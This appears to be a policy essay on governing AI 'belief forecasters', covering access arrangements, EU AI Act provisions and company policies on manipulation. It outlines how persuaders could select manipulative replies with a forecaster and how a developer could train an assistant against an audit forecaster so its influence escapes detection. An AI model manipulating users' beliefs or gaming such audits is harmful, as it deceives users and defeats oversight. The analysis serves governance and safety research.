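The archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* accompanies a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The archive contains tables with identifying details removed, but no raw survey exports or code. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their testing protocols and materials so that others could run similar experiments on manipulation.

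Privacy concerns have thus protected the part of Hackenburg and colleagues' data that would be most useful to a persuader. This safeguard against misuse is fragile because it would disappear if someone found a reliable way to anonymise the conversations. Researchers who want to prevent misuse would have to consider it separately from privacy when deciding whether to release large sets of transcripts with belief ratings.

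### Four ways to hold the technology

Releasing the forecaster openly would let anyone test a developer's claims and would prevent anyone from monopolising it, but the release could not be undone. Persuaders could use the forecaster to choose more persuasive replies, and a developcould train an assistant against it until the assistant's influence no longer showed up in the forecasts. The forecaster would then be a poor choice for an independent audit.

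Giving access only to vetted auditors reduces both problems, but an auditor who can submit any reply and receive a score can still use the scores to choose between drafts. A service could instead return only the average forecast for a batch of at least 1,000 conversations. That would be enough to compare two versions of an assistant, but not to pick the best of 12 drafts. The service would also have to reject batches of near-identical conversations, since someone could otherwise submit 1,000 copies of each draft.

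The volume of requests would also help reveal misuse. Comparing two versions of an assistant with 16,000 conversations each takes 32,000 forecasts, while choosing among 12 drafts for every reply in 10,000 seven-turn conversations takes 840,000.

An outside body could run the forecaster itself and publish the results. AISI has relevant experience from its work with Hackenburg and colleagues. But the body would need access to users' private conversations or permission to test the assistant on volunteers. A government that owns a forecaster might also be tempted to use it on its citizens. An independent institution that reports publicly on its work would carry less of that risk.

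Outsiders can sometimes study a company's product without its permission. According to *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, only social media platforms have had the power to study the effects of their ranking algorithms. The researchers developed a method that reorders people's feeds in real time without the platform's permission, and tested it on 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A similar tool could collect volunteers' conversations with an assistant and their ratings of their own beliefs. But it would work only for released versions of the assistant, and volunteers may differ from other users.

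Keeping the forecaster in-house is the simplest arrangement because the company already has the conversations and can act on the results at once. It could publish rules stating whether any reward depends on users' beliefs and what reference it uses, but checking that it follows them is difficult. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the company's published rules of behaviour. These tests examine a model's replies, and two models trained on very different rewards can give similar replies. An outsider would therefore also need to see training records.

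A combination seems better than any of these alone. Researchers could publish methods and small test sets, while an outside body could hold the large transcript sets and run a forecaster that returns only averages. Companies could still run their own forecasters, and the outside body could check the results with a forecaster that the companies had never trained against.

### The law in the European Union

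No rule in force in December 2026 deals specifically with belief forecasters, but several cover manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only when a practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also concerns distorted behaviour, so a false belief that never affects what someone does would fall outside it.

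The Act exempts research and development done before a system reaches the market, so the ban would not stop a company from training a model on belief forecasts in its laboratory. Once the model was in use, a regulator might treat the training reward as evidence that the company meant to distort people's behaviour. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. But a system can break the ban even if nobody intended it to manipulate, for instance if it learned manipulative techniques from human feedback.

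The Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that regulators can request, including "what the model is designed to optimise for". A company that rewarded its model for predicted belief change should therefore have to record that it did so. The public has no right to see the record, and the requirement does not apply to most openly licensed models below the Act's top risk category.

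The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for models in that category. Companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation, which includes distorting the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training the small Llama model took about 7.5 × 10²³, roughly a thirteenth of that. With a forecaster choosing its replies, this model was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a highly persuasive system can fall below a threshold based on training computation.

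### Company policies

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if the model could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of the reward used to train it, so a model trained on belief forecasts would reach it only if it was persuasive enough.

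OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025 by removing persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It said that the framework was for severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour and on investigating misuse such as covert influence campaigns. The rules in force at the time included one against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The change is consistent with the small effects that Kalla found in ordinary use, but it means no level of persuasive ability can delay a release under that framework.

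Those rules are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) commits not to allow the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. The commitment applies to business customers as well as to ChatGPT, so it would cover a customer who used an OpenAI model to choose manipulative replies for thousands of people.

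Another rule forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the assistant is supposed to compare the options without pushing the paid one. The rule does not stop other businesses from using the assistant to sell. In another example, a shop instructs the assistant to steer customers towards its own products, and the assistant correctly does so.

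OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the rule on revenue is also a commitment about training. OpenAI intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit them. Rewarding ChatGPT for making users believe in a paid product would break this commitment, though rewarding it for making their beliefs more accurate probably would not. The Model Spec does not set out exactly how OpenAI trains its models, so readers cannot check which rewards it uses. The main changes in August 2026, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), concerned other matters, such as teenagers and questions based on false premises.

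Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a stricter standard for influence. Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should be suspicious of any influence it would not be comfortable disclosing. Anthropic also does not want people to return to Claude out of compulsion. Training an assistant simply to maximise belief shift would conflict with these aims. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models but not all of its specialised ones, so it might not apply to a separate forecaster.

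The table compares how far each rule would reach.

| Rule | Training an assistant on belief forecasts | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative techniques | Not covered before release | Covered if significant and linked to distorted behaviour |
| EU documentation duty | Regulators can ask what the model optimises for | Not covered |
| EU code of practice | Part of the risk assessment for the most capable models | Covered when large in scale |
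| Google DeepMind's threshold | Relevant only if the model becomes persuasive enough | Covers the potential for severe harm |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not covered | Persuasion no longer tracked |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Conflicts with stated aims if done for OpenAI's revenue | Covers targeted or large-scale manipulation |
| Anthropic's constitution | Conflicts with stated aims for Claude | Covers manipulation by Claude |

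The supplement company from the earlier example could avoid most of these rules. Suppose it downloaded a small open model, trained its own forecaster and sent customers whichever replies the forecaster predicted would raise their belief the most. The AI companies' policies would not bind it, and its model would be too small to be covered by the code of practice. The EU's ban would apply only if customers were likely to suffer significant harm, such as by giving up an effective treatment. Ordinary consumer law against misleading advertising would probably threaten the company more directly, but enforcement would depend on someone noticing what the assistant told each customer.
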